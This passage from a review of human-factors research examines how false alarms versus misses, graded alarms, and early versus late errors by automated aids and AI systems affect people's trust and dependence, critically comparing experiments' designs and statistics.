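| Silences that were correct | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| Participants agreed with true alarms | 93% | 100% |
| Participants agreed with false alarms | 35% | none occurred |
| Participants agreed with correct silences | 92% | 82% |
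| Participants agreed with misses | none occurred | 5% |
| Participants' sensitivity (d′) | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to report a failure | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid detected failures less accurately than those with the miss-prone aid. They also did worse than the group with no aid, which had a sensitivity of 3.03 and took 0.82 seconds to report a failure. The miss-prone group did not differ significantly from the unaided group in sensitivity or response time.

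Most of the lost accuracy seems to have come from believing false alarms, not from ignoring true ones. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid still reported 93% of the failures it announced. But they also accepted 35% of its false alarms, so they wrongly reported a failure in about 30% of the trials without one, compared with 18% in the miss-prone group. Dixon and colleagues interpret the 35% as a sign of low compliance, because people rejected the other 65%, but someone who read the gauge correctly every time would have rejected them all. The cry-wolf effect is clearer in the response times. The false-alarm-prone group took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, presumably because they stopped to check, while the group with the perfect aid took 0.41 seconds.

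Misses had no such effect on the response to alarms. People with the miss-prone aid responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid.

To measure reliance, Dixon and colleagues looked at tracking error between the start of each trial and the first alarm or failure, when a participant who relied on the aid could ignore the gauge. Average error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The technical report gives averages of 98 without an aid and 131 with the perfect aid, but it also states that the perfect aid may have reduced tracking error, so the two figures are probably swapped. Swapping them would make little difference to the main comparison, because both are well below the averages for the unreliable aids.

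The tracking result is the main evidence that false alarms lower reliance as well as compliance. The false-alarm group tracked worse than the group with the perfect aid, even in trials where the aid stayed silent and nothing failed. Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations. Frequent alarms may disrupt attention, or false alarms may be so noticeable that people come to see the aid as generally error-prone. People may also look at the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster, but the researchers doubt this explanation because responses were slow.

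Tracking may have been worse with the false-alarm-prone aid because participants were preparing for the next alarm, not because they doubted the aid's silences. This explanation deserves more weight than the paper gives it. The aid sounded in nine trials out of ten, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Someone who expects to check the gauge that often has good reason to work out the permitted range early, whereas someone with the perfect aid never needs to read the gauge. Participants also agreed with 92% of the false-alarm-prone aid's silences, almost the same as the 93% for the perfect aid.

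Each group had only about eight people (the miss-prone group had seven, after the researchers excluded one for very poor tracking). With groups of eight, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large. The experiment therefore cannot show that the two unreliable aids disrupted tracking equally, or that misses never affect compliance.

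The researchers also told participants in advance which kind of error to expect. Someone who knows that every alarm is true has no reason to doubt one, however many failures the aid misses. This makes the experiment a better test of how people handle an aid with known faults than of how errors change their opinion of it. Dixon and colleagues did not ask participants about trust, although they conclude that the two kinds of error affect "operator trust" differently.

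Both aids were also far less accurate than the people using them. The aids were right 60% of the time, while the unaided sensitivity of 3.03 corresponds to about 93% correct answers if people have no bias toward either answer. The results show which of two bad aids does more harm when people try to use it, and may not apply to a good detector with a low threshold.

### Drone pilots and collision alerts

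Dixon and Wickens had seen a similar pattern in an experiment published in 2006, in which pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored four gauges. As Dixon and colleagues summarise it, more misses affected only reliance, while more false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance. The evidence that false alarms affected reliance was weak because the measures of the pilots' other work were not very sensitive, so Dixon and colleagues used a continuous tracking task in the later experiment and had the automation make many more errors.

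In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) repeated part of the drone experiment with an eye tracker. Thirty-nine student pilots flew to set locations, reported what they saw there, looked for camouflaged targets on the way and watched for ten system failures. Both unreliable aids were right 60% of the time. One produced three false alarms and one miss, while the other produced one false alarm and three misses. The pilots knew which error would be more common.

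When workload was low, every group caught every failure. When pilots were busy inspecting a target, those without an aid caught 92% of failures, those with the miss-prone aid 58% and those with the false-alarm-prone aid 42%. During busy periods, pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took an average of 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert. Those with the miss-prone aid took 4 seconds, as did those with a perfect aid. Once they looked, pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid also seem to have spent several more seconds checking before they responded.

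Between alerts, pilots with the miss-prone aid spent 18.6% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 11.3% for the false-alarm-prone group and 5.7% for the group with a perfect aid. They also found fewer of the camouflaged targets, 61% against 75%, although the differences in target detection between the groups were not statistically significant. So misses took attention away from the pilots' other work, and false alarms delayed their response to the failures. But false alarms also had some effect on reliance, because pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid watched the gauges about twice as much as those with a perfect one.

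Such large effects are surprising, because the two aids differed by only two false alarms and two misses. The pilots may therefore have been responding mainly to what the researchers told them.

Two years later, Wickens and Colcombe found an advantage for the aid with more false alarms. Student pilots did a tracking task while an alert system warned them of conflicts (aircraft that would pass too close). In the first experiment, the system missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms in 80 encounters. In the second, with 12 new pilots, it missed 4 conflicts and gave 16 false alarms. Pilots in the second experiment were far better at telling conflicts from harmless encounters (a sensitivity of 3.38 compared with 1.89), and their average tracking error was lower (245 compared with 274). They responded to conflicts about a second later, but only in some conditions.

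Wickens and Colcombe call the first system miss-prone, but its errors were evenly split between misses and false alarms. The second system's alerts were true only slightly less often than the first's (72% against 78%), and its silences were correct more often (82% against 71%). In the gauge experiment, by contrast, 56% of alarms were true with one aid and 100% with the other. A moderate number of extra false alarms may therefore be worth accepting in return for fewer misses, even if a large number is not.

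The size of the benefit is uncertain. The two experiments used different pilots, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain why detection improved so much when the two alert systems were almost equally sensitive. Slower responses may explain part of the improvement, as the researchers had predicted. They also warned against applying the result to systems where targets are rare and well under half of alarms are true.

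### Whether false alarms also reduce reliance

In the gauge experiment one predictive value was always 100%, which could explain why false alarms appeared to affect both kinds of dependence and misses only one. In 2009 Stephen Rice reported an experiment with less extreme aids, which were right between 55% and 100% of the time. False alarms reduced compliance greatly and reliance slightly, while misses reduced reliance greatly and compliance slightly.

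Wiczorek and colleagues gave 60 students an aid that made both kinds of error. The students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Two seconds before each image, a red or green light indicated whether the digit would be there. For half of the students, red was right 90% of the time, and green was right either 75% or 95% of the time. For the other half, green was right 90% of the time and red varied. After every trial, the students learned whether their own answer had been correct.

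The students' response to a green light depended on how often the red light was right, but their response to a red light did not depend on how often green was right. When red was right only 75% of the time, students showed no sign of using the green light, although green was right nine times out of ten. This is a clearer example of miscalibrated dependence than anything in the gauge experiment, because these students ignored information that could have helped them.

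The experiment also casts doubt on Rice and McCarley's 2011 idea that the asymmetry arises because false alarms are easier to notice. Every trial had a visible light, and participants got feedback on both kinds of error, yet the asymmetry remained. Wiczorek and colleagues say people may still pay more attention to warnings than to all-clears. They also mention work by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in the share of true alarms. That result suggests that reliance is the more fragile behaviour, whichever error occurs.

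People's beliefs about an aid may differ from how they use it. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) found the same asymmetry in participants' behaviour but not in their subjective estimates, on which the irrelevant error rate had no significant effect. People may therefore know that an all-clear is reliable and still check for themselves.

### Effects on rated trust

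There is less evidence on rated trust, and it is less consistent. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust links errors to behaviour only when operators can clearly choose whether to depend on the aid and depending on it carries a risk. Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2019), in *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust*, summarise the experiment as finding that false alarms lowered trust more than misses did, and that the level of risk did not significantly change this difference. In the military experiment in Hoff and Bashir's review, misses lowered trust more than false alarms did.

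A 2023 experiment on detecting underwater mines found that trust in an automated aid fell by about the same amount over the session whether its errors were mostly false alarms or mostly misses. Fifty students searched 340 sonar images with advice from the aid and from a supposed human teammate, whose answers were also programmed. For one group, the aid gave a false alarm in 25% of trials and a miss in 5.6%. For the other, the researchers reversed these rates, so the aid was wrong in 30.6% of trials in both groups. The students completed a trust questionnaire before they started and after each of three blocks of images.

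The students received no feedback during the main task, which probably explains much of this result. A student looking at a murky sonar image could not tell whether the aid had mistaken a rock for a mine. The researchers also suspect that their description of the aid made students more forgiving of its errors. They had told students that the aid compared objects with a database of known mine characteristics, so students could see a false alarm on a mine-shaped rock as the system working as intended.

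The type of error did affect how students saw themselves and their teammate. In the group whose aid mostly missed mines, students became more confident in their own ability over the session, and they trusted the human teammate more than the other group did. A student who thinks she has found a mine that the aid missed gives herself some credit for it. People tend to use automation when they trust it more than themselves, so an aid that misses targets could lose users even if their rating of it stays the same.

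In driving, misses might reduce trust more than false alarms do, because a miss can cause a crash. Zhao and colleagues predicted this in a plan for an experiment with 80 participants in a simulated car. Participants would look for the letter Q among many Os while the car drove, earning one point for each Q and losing five whenever the emergency brake activated. Some would get false warnings of a stopped vehicle, some would get no warning of a real one, some would experience both errors, and some would experience neither. They also expected errors to reduce trust more on straight roads than on curvy ones, because drivers would think straight roads were easier for the car to handle.

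Zhao and colleagues based these predictions partly on evidence about performance. They describe work by Sanchez and colleagues in which false alarms reduced performance on the driving task and misses reduced performance on the other task, much as in the drone study. But a driver who looks up from her phone more often after a miss has not necessarily lost more trust than one who ignores a false alarm. She may trust the system as much as the other driver does and know which part of its output to check.

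People who use office software have also preferred false alarms to misses. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (2019), Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett tested an AI that looked for meeting requests in emails. They compared two versions that were both 50% accurate, one tuned to avoid false alarms and the other to avoid misses. Users generally judged the version that avoided false alarms to be worse, and they thought the two versions differed greatly in accuracy.

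A likely reason is that checking the AI's suggestions takes little effort. If the AI highlights a sentence that isn't a meeting request, the user can see the mistake at a glance and move on. If it misses a request, she has to find the sentence herself and set up the meeting by hand, which is the work the AI was supposed to save her.

Kocielnik and colleagues also tried three ways to give people realistic expectations of the assistant before they used it. They displayed its expected accuracy, explained with examples how it recognised requests, or gave users a control to adjust how it made decisions. The control lets users choose which kind of error they would rather put up with, so the designer does not have to guess. That seems sensible for email, where each user lives with the results of her own choice. It would make less sense for baggage screening, where a missed weapon would mostly harm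 passengers.

### What decides the result

These experiments disagree partly because they differ in how serious each type of error is. That includes the effort of dealing with the error, which can be very small for a false alarm. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014), 60 students operated a simulated drill with an aid that sounded a tone to signal that a cart in a hidden window was full. The aid had four versions, equally sensitive but with different thresholds. Their hit rates ranged from 67% to 91%, and their false-alarm rates from 3% to 15%.

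The students responded to about 97% of the tones with every version. They also checked the cart without a tone about equally often with every version, so misses did not visibly reduce their reliance either. The drill earned 3 minerals per second, and a full cart was worth 100. If a check took two seconds, the students lost 6 minerals by making it, so checking was worthwhile whenever the chance of a full cart was above 6%. In these conditions, the scoring gave them no reason to stop responding to the tone. Zuniga and colleagues give the same explanation, and note that behaviour might change if students lost more by checking.

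Their students also never learned directly that the aid had missed a cart. As in the mine search, people can hardly lose trust over an error they don't know about. In the gauge experiment, the red flash at the end of a trial could reveal a failure that the participant had overlooked, but ordinary work often has no such signal. The airport screener finds out about a false alarm within two minutes but may never find out about a missed knife. Experiments that reveal both errors equally show how people weigh errors they know about, which can make misses seem more damaging to trust than they would be in practice, where most go unnoticed.

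The effect of false alarms also depends on how well people can judge an alarm for themselves. In one experiment, people judged whether blood was flowing through vessels in images, with advice from an AI. They were already good at recognising vessels where blood was flowing, so when the researchers tuned the AI to miss less and give more false positives, they could easily reject the extra false positives, and their accuracy improved. Dixon and colleagues deliberately made the gauge in their experiment hard to read, which may be why participants accepted a third of the false alarms.

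Total accuracy can hide such differences. For example, a home energy monitor might identify the right appliance 85% to 90% of the time but keep confusing the same two appliances, so it may never show the owner which of the two is wasting electricity.

Workload increases the harm from both errors. The drone pilots caught every failure when they had little else to do, so the difference between the aids appeared only when they were busy. Someone with spare time can check every alarm and also watch the gauge when no alarm sounds. When she has too much to do, she tends to delay responding to alarms if the aid is prone to false alarms, and she takes time from her other tasks if it is prone to misses. Which is worse depends on whether the alarm or the other work is more important, and laboratory scores may not reflect this. In the drone study, pilots protected their main flying task from both kinds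 of error.

Most of these experiments used a base rate much higher than in many real jobs, often 50%. This let researchers produce as many misses as false alarms without running thousands of trials, but when the base rate is low, false alarms can far outnumber misses. In the airport example with weapons in 1% of bags, the low-threshold software gave 495 false alarms and 5 misses. Even if each miss reduced the screener's trust 50 times as much as a false alarm, and she discovered every miss, the false alarms would reduce her trust more in total.

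### Graded alarms

If the main problem is that too many alarms are false, a designer can use a likelihood alarm, which indicates how likely a problem is. It has at least two thresholds. A case that passes only the lower one triggers a warning that something may be wrong, and a case that passes the higher one triggers a full alarm.

For example, the airport software flagged 590 bags with the low threshold, 95 of which contained a weapon, and 182 bags with the high threshold, 83 of which did. If it used both thresholds, it would give 182 alarms, 46% of them true, and 408 warnings, of which 12, or 3%, would be true. If the screener opened the alarm bags first, she would find 83 of the 95 weapons after less than a third of the searches. Unlike a single alarm, the two signals would show her which flagged bags are more likely to contain a weapon, but the software would still miss the 5 weapons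 that the low threshold misses and would be no better at telling weapons from hair dryers.

An experiment with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant provides some of the best evidence for this approach. Participants ordered chemicals and, every eight seconds, decided whether to repair a container of the finished product. Half had an ordinary alarm and half a likelihood alarm with the same lower threshold. In a block of 100 containers, the likelihood system divided its 68 alerts into 52 warnings and 16 alarms, 14 of which were true.

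Among participants who could not check the containers themselves, those with the ordinary system responded to 67% of its alarms. Those with the likelihood system responded to 99% of its alarms and 31% of its warnings, and they made fewer wrong decisions overall. They also completed more chemical orders, which suggests that they had more attention to spare. Other participants could click a button to see whether a container was faulty. They made equally few wrong decisions with either system, but those with the likelihood system still completed more orders. They checked only 37% of its alarms, while those with the ordinary system checked 92%.

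People also rated the likelihood system as more trustworthy, although both systems had the same lower threshold. The researchers suggest that a false warning hardly counts as an error, because the system only indicated a possible problem. The extra trust seems justified to some extent, since the likelihood system gave people more information. But when people could check the containers, trust in the likelihood system fell during the session and trust in the ordinary one rose slightly.

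Wickens and Colcombe, however, found no general benefit from a three-level alert in their two experiments. Pilots tracked slightly worse with it in the first, and in the second they detected conflicts less accurately with it when tracking was difficult. One objection is that the alert's middle level marked encounters at a particular distance, so it did not strictly indicate probability. An earlier experiment by Sorkin and colleagues, published in 1988, found that likelihood alarms improved responses to the alerts when the other task was hard, but it had only four participants.

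None of these results show how people would treat warnings that are almost always false. In the chemical plant, the cry-wolf effect shifted to the warnings, most of which people ignored when they couldn't check them. This did little harm there, because critical events were fairly common and the clearest cases triggered a full alarm. If the screener likewise opened only a random 31% of the bags that triggered a warning, she would let through about 8 of the 12 weapons in the flagged bags, plus the 5 that the software missed.

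## Experiments that vary when the error occurs

Researchers isolate the effect of timing by keeping the errors the same and changing only when they occur in the session. Some have found that early errors harm trust more, as Hoff and Bashir's review suggested, while others have found that late errors do. "Early" and "late" also mean different things in different experiments. An early error may be one mistake on the first trial or twenty in a row, and a late error may be on the last trial or be followed by several correct ones.

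### Robots that fail early, halfway or late

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), people drove a real robot through a slalom course. They could let the robot steer itself or switch to sharing control with it. They also had a second task and little time, so they needed the robot's help. In some runs, the robot's steering became unreliable for a stretch near the start, in the middle or near the end. After each wrong turn, an audio message gave the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty for them.

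These drops in reliability affected operators' trust, as well as when and how often they switched modes. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalysed the data and counted 125 switches in runs with an early drop, 181 in runs with a middle drop and 94 in runs with a late drop. Runs with a late drop may have had the fewest switches because operators had little time left to react, but that can't explain why runs with an early drop had fewer switches than runs with a middle drop.

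The evidence on how quickly operators reacted is contradictory. In the original analysis, they took twice as long to switch out of autonomous mode when the drop came in the middle as when it came early. Kaniarasu and colleagues looked only at switches prompted by a warning, and found that operators were slowest, and let more warnings pass before switching, when the drop came early. The researchers suggest that people take longer to recognise a fault near the start, before they know how the robot normally behaves. But this result rests on only 39 of the 400 switches.

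Trust and dependence also moved in opposite directions. Among operators who switched after a warning, those who had received more warnings reported lower trust (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more of the run in autonomous mode (a correlation of 0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suspect that operators of a robot that keeps failing can't tell its mistakes from their own, and settle for the easier way of driving.

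In the 2012 experiment, operators filled in a trust questionnaire at the end of each run. In a 2013 follow-up, Desai and colleagues also asked about trust repeatedly during the drive. Twelve people took part, and 16 more drove with added feedback from the robot. Yanco, one of the researchers, reports in the slides *Designing Robots for Humans* that early drops in reliability affected trust during the run differently from middle or late ones. She adds that a survey at the end can hide this difference, because people remember the beginning and end of an experience best.

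One measure in the slides is the area under each person's trust curve. This is in effect an average over the whole run, so it makes an early drop look worse than a late one of the same size. The result is therefore good evidence that people noticed the early drop and rated the robot lower for it, but weaker evidence that the early drop reduced trust more than a late one.

The word "early" is also ambiguous in the 2012 experiment, because each operator drove several runs, in varying order. An early drop in an operator's third run came after two complete runs with the same robot, so it was early in the run but not in the operator's use of the robot.

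### Long runs of errors at the start

The clearest case of lasting damage to trust comes from people who knew a lot about insects. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label supposedly from an AI and a highlighted region that explained the label. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and the others all the wrong ones. Of the 111 people in the analysis, 55 had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest knew little or nothing about it. Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five images.

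Experts who saw the errors first gave much lower ratings on average than experts who saw them last. The order made no significant difference for novices.

The averages are less impressive than they look, because anyone who kept an accurate count would produce a large gap between them. If a participant reported the percentage of labels that had been right so far, her eight ratings would average 80 if the right labels came first and 17 if the wrong ones did, although her last rating would be 47.5 either way.

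The experts' estimates of the AI's accuracy are better evidence, because the experts gave them at the end, when everyone had seen the same 40 labels. Those who had seen the errors first gave lower estimates. If they had simply kept count, the order would have made no difference, and if they had given more weight to recent labels, their estimates would have been higher, because they had just seen 19 correct labels in a row. On the final trust questionnaire, though, the effect of order just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

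The experts' comments are consistent with their estimates. Of the 28 who saw the right labels first, 21 wrote that their trust began high and then fell. Of the 27 who saw the wrong labels first, only 8 wrote that their trust rose. Another 11 expressed strong distrust throughout, and 5 wrote that their trust fell, even though the AI had stopped making mistakes. One expert noticed the improvement but had already found the misidentifications "too scandalous".

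Novices probably didn't react to the order because they couldn't recognise the errors. They overestimated the AI's accuracy in both orders. Nourani and colleagues say novices might behave like the experts on a task where they could judge the labels themselves. The result therefore applies to people who can recognise errors, whatever their training.

It also concerns an extreme kind of early error, in which the AI gets its first 21 answers wrong. That gives an expert good reason to think the AI is broken, much more than a baggage screener has when the software mistakes one hair dryer for a weapon on the first morning.

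*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) spread the errors over several days. In three sessions, two days apart, 201 people searched a housing website for the one house out of 12 that met a list of requirements, and earned a small bonus for finding it. They could search by hand or click a button for a suggestion, which they could check before submitting. Within a session, the system's suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. The eight groups of about 25 people covered every possible order of sessions with correct and wrong suggestions. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each session.

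Participants whose only good session came first trusted the system more, averaged over the week, than those whose only good session came last (p = 0.013). Those who had it in the middle did not differ significantly from either group. Among participants with two good sessions and one bad one, the position of the bad session made no significant difference.

Order would again affect the average rating of a participant who kept count of the correct suggestions. The table gives the average of her three ratings if each was the percentage of suggestions that had been right so far. It also gives the average for a participant who judged the system only by the latest session.

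| Order of sessions | Average if she counts everything | Average if only the latest session matters |
|---|---|---|
| good, bad, bad | 61 | 33 |
| bad, good, bad | 28 | 33 |
| bad, bad, good | 11 | 33 |
| good, good, bad | 89 | 67 |
| good, bad, good | 72 | 67 |
| bad, good, good | 39 | 67 |

The results for one good session look like a weaker version of the first column. The results for two good sessions look more like the second column, because simple counting predicts a 50-point gap between the best and worst orders and Tolmeijer and colleagues found no significant gap. They take the first result as evidence that first impressions matter, and suggest that a mostly reliable system may outweigh a bad first impression. A simpler explanation is that people remembered earlier sessions but gave the latest more weight. With so few people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a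 moderate effect.

Few people stopped asking for suggestions after bad early sessions. In the group whose first two sessions were bad, 63% of participants still asked for a suggestion in each of the third session's two searches, compared with 71% in the first search. Use fell much further in the group that never received a right answer, from 54% to 29%. Getting a suggestion took one click, and people could check it before submitting, so they had little reason to give up on the system permanently.

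### A single error and the advice that follows it

Kim, Yang and Zhang reported two experiments in *When Algorithms Err* (2023) in which a predictive algorithm with an otherwise good record made one substantial error. The error came either when people had just begun to use the algorithm or after they had used it for a long time. People depended on the algorithm much less after the early error, and the reduction lasted. The late error had a smaller effect, which wore off.

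Timing no longer had a significant effect when users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions, possibly because they could reduce their reliance gradually instead of quitting. The Bayesian user who quits below 0.75, for example, stops using the machine completely after a failure on the first trial. If she could give its predictions a little less weight instead, she would keep finding out how good they are.

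Control may also make errors feel less threatening, because the user can correct the next one herself. Either way, the finding suggests that early errors cause a lasting drop in dependence partly because of the choices the system offers. But a non-significant effect does not prove that timing no longer mattered at all.

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, measured both trust and dependence. They asked 208 people to evaluate 14 legal cases, each once before and once after seeing an AI's advice. Trust fell significantly after an early error and after a late one, and recovered quickly both times. Dependence fell significantly only after the early error, and it recovered too.

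Kahr and colleagues attribute this to the good advice before the late error, which gave people time to build trust and made them more tolerant. That fits the Bayesian account, in which a failure changes a firm belief less than a weak one. It also helps explain how a late error could lower trust but not dependence, because someone who trusts an adviser very much can lose some trust and still have enough to follow the advice.

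A significant fall in dependence after an early error and a non-significant fall after a late one do not show that the two falls differ. For example, if dependence fell by 10 points after the early error and 6 after the late one, and the test could detect only falls of 8 points or more, only the first fall would be significant, even though the 4-point difference between them might be due to chance.

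*The Trust Recovery Journey* also differs from *When Algorithms Err* on how long the damage lasts. Kahr's participants returned to following the advice within a few cases. Because they judged every case both before and after the advice, they still saw the AI's good answers after a bad one, whether or not they meant to use them.

### Experiments in which late errors did more harm

For *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images with an AI's classifications. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played social media moderators protecting children from harmful pictures. Depending on the group, the AI either made no errors or gave one false alarm, which came on the first image, on the last image or at a random point. Another 117 people had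 already judged which false alarms were severe and which were mild. Participants rated their trust once, from 1 to 5, after the last image.

Average trust was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. The difference of 0.10 is 2.5% of the scale's 4-point range. The user from the earlier example who moves her estimate 20% of the way towards each new outcome would end at 98% after the early error and 79% after the late one, a difference of 19 percentage points. People in this experiment therefore seem much closer to keeping count than to judging the AI by its last few answers, although a trust rating is not the same as an estimated percentage.

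Severity mattered more than timing. Trust averaged 2.72 after a severe late error and 3.35 after a mild late one. A mild error on the last image left trust higher than the 3.11 average for early errors, mild and severe combined. This suggests that lateness does not reduce trust by itself.

The statistical evidence on timing is fairly weak. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no errors, timing still had a significant effect (p = 0.047), but its interaction with severity did not (p = 0.08). Significant differences between individual groups appeared only in the military setting, where people trusted the AI less after a severe late error than after a mild late error, a mild early error or no error. Freel and colleagues do not list a significant difference between severe late and severe early errors, the comparison that would isolate timing. Each of the 16 groups had only about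 23 people.

Participants' comments suggest why the setting mattered. A social media moderator who saw an error on the first image wrote that the AI went from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". A military operator who saw the same pattern decided that the later successes meant nothing, because the AI was "capable of making substantial mistakes". The moderator treated the error as one result among 14, while the operator took it as proof of what the AI might do. The operator's reasoning applies whenever the error occurs, so it is odd that severe errors matter less when they come early. Perhaps many participants found the last image easier to remember when asked about trust.

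Freel and colleagues also warn that a company could exploit this by arranging a system's outputs so that a session ends well. A buyer who surveys staff only at the end of a product demonstration would be vulnerable to this.

Mesters found a similar result in *When the AI is wrong*, presented in Berlin in 2025. Participants estimated what percentage of an image was orange, which represented a reactive substance in a chemical container. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The AI was faulty in 10% of trials, which came early for some people and late for others. Mesters expected early errors to reduce trust and dependence more than late ones. But the 197 people in the analysis rated the AI as more trustworthy when the errors came early, and the weight they gave its advice did not differ significantly between the two groups.

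Mesters suggests that many participants may not have noticed the errors. That could explain the result for weight on advice, since it is hard to see that an estimate of orange pixels is wrong. But it doesn't explain why the ratings differed, which would be unlikely if nobody had noticed the errors. More likely, people noticed the errors and thought less of the AI, but still considered its estimates better than their own guesses.

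In 2023 Wang, Lu and colleagues studied runs of errors in a system for solving CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The errors came in a run near the start, middle or end, or did not form a run. Trust was lower with runs of errors even though the system's average reliability was the same. It was significantly lower after a late run than without a run. Wang and colleagues relate this to the peak-end rule, the idea that people judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end.

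Comparing a late run of errors with no run can't show that a late run does more harm than an early one. The finding about runs is still useful, because many experiments on timing bunch their errors together. When Nourani and colleagues put 21 wrong labels at the start, they changed when the errors occurred and also put them in one long run. An expert might have been more forgiving of the same 21 errors if the AI had got a few labels right in between.

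The idea that recent errors matter most is older than Hoff and Bashir's review. In a Georgia Tech dissertation, *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) had people steer a simulated farm vehicle along a track by hand while an imperfect aid warned them of obstacles. The aid made its errors throughout the session, only in the first half or only in the second half. The more recent the errors, the less people trusted the aid and the less reliable they thought it was.

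Sanchez also compared younger with older adults. The older adults adjusted to the aid's particular faults, but more slowly. This makes an early error harder to define, because a slower learner may still be forming a first opinion when a faster learner has settled on one. People with experience of farm vehicles were less likely to depend on the aid's alarms, so knowledge of the subject affected how people treated the machine, as it did with the insects.

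### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments on the features most likely to explain their conflicting results. It leaves out the CAPTCHA experiment because its main result compares late errors with no run of errors.

| Experiment | Errors | Measure and timing | Could users stop using the system? | Which timing did more harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2013 robot runs that Yanco describes | A stretch of unreliable steering | Trust, repeatedly during the run | Yes, by changing mode | Early |
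| Nourani and colleagues | 21 wrong labels in a row | Trust every five images, estimated accuracy at the end | No | Early, for experts |
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | Wrong suggestions for whole sessions | Trust after each session | Yes | Early, but only with one good session in three |
| *When Algorithms Err* | One substantial error | Dependence after the error | Amount of control varied | Early, unless users had more control |
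| Kahr and colleagues | Occasional wrong advice | Trust and dependence over 14 cases | They could ignore advice, but still saw it | Early, for dependence |
| Freel and colleagues | One false alarm, mild or severe | Trust, once at the end | No | Late, if severe |
| Mesters | Faulty estimates in 10% of trials | Trust questionnaire and weight on advice | They could ignore advice, but still saw it | Late for trust, neither for dependence |
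| Sanchez | Several errors in one half of the session | Trust and reliability questionnaire | They could choose not to depend on it | Late |

The timing of trust measurements explains much of the difference between these experiments' results. Experiments that measured trust repeatedly found more harm from early errors, while those that used a single questionnaire mostly found more harm from late ones. The same people could produce both results, because a single rating at the end gives more weight to recent errors, while an average over the session counts an early drop in trust many times.

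However, the timing of measurement does not explain everything, because at least some early errors have effects that later successes don't remove. The insect experts gave their accuracy estimates at the end, and those who had seen errors first were still more negative. *When Algorithms Err* also describes a lasting reduction in dependence.

Late errors also affected trust and dependence differently. Two experiments found that a late error harmed dependence less than an early one, but where the researchers measured both, trust still suffered. In Kahr's experiment, trust fell after the late error too. In Mesters's, ratings were lower after late errors, while the weight people gave to advice stayed the same. So people may rate a system harshly after a recent mistake and still follow it. Their behaviour seems to change more when the mistake comes before they have decided whether the system is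 useful.

But Mesters, using nearly the same method as Kahr and colleagues, also found no effect of early errors on dependence. The two tasks may have differed in how obvious the errors were. Someone reading a legal case can think of reasons why the advice is wrong, while someone estimating orange pixels has only a rough impression to compare with a precise-looking number.

Severity explains less about the effect of timing than the military result suggests. The error in *When Algorithms Err* was also substantial, but it did more harm early than late. Freel and colleagues cite an experiment by Rossi and colleagues in which severe errors by a companion robot damaged trust more at the beginning of an interaction than at the end. A severe error probably makes any effect of timing easier to detect, but it does not determine whether early or late errors are worse.

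These experiments give only limited support to the hot stove effect, in which people stop using a system after a bad start and never see it do well. The insect experts could not leave, and many kept their low opinion through 19 correct labels. Confirmatory bias explains this better, since sceptical people may dismiss good results as luck. The house hunters could have stopped asking for suggestions, but most didn't. Only the result on user control clearly points to people's ability to use or avoid a system as an explanation, and that experiment varied control over the predictions, not simply the freedom to leave.

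Laboratory experiments are a poor way to study whether people quit using a system, because researchers pay participants to finish and give them few alternatives. If early errors do most of their damage by making people quit, these experiments will understate that damage.

A better test would measure trust and dependence just before the error, just after it, ten trials later and at the end of the session, for both early and late errors. This would separate the size of the drop from its duration and from the final level. Even if an early error caused the larger drop, a late error could leave people with less trust at the end because the session stopped before they recovered. A fair comparison would require the session to continue for at least ten trials after the late error.

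### Early errors and first failures

Most experiments with a single error vary both its timing and the number of successes before it. When the only error comes on the last image, it is late, but it is also the first failure after an unbroken run of successes. In ordinary use, a late error is often not the first. By the sixth month, the baggage screener has opened hundreds of bags because of false alarms, so another false alarm caused by a hair dryer is a late error of a familiar kind. If she then learns that the software missed a knife, that may be the first miss she knows of.

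Good service before a first failure reduces the loss of trust for someone who expects occasional errors, as it did for the Bayesian user who started from Beta(8,2), but increases it for someone who has come to think the machine is flawless. The user who began 90% sure that a machine never errs would lose 36 points after a failure on the first trial and 40 after a first failure on the twentieth, because by then she would be almost certain that it never errs.

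Kahr and colleagues' explanation fits the first case, and the military operator who saw one error as proof that the AI could make substantial mistakes is closer to the second. A long good record protects trust in one experiment and not in another, perhaps because the effect depends on whether people have learned that the machine is usually right or that it is always right.

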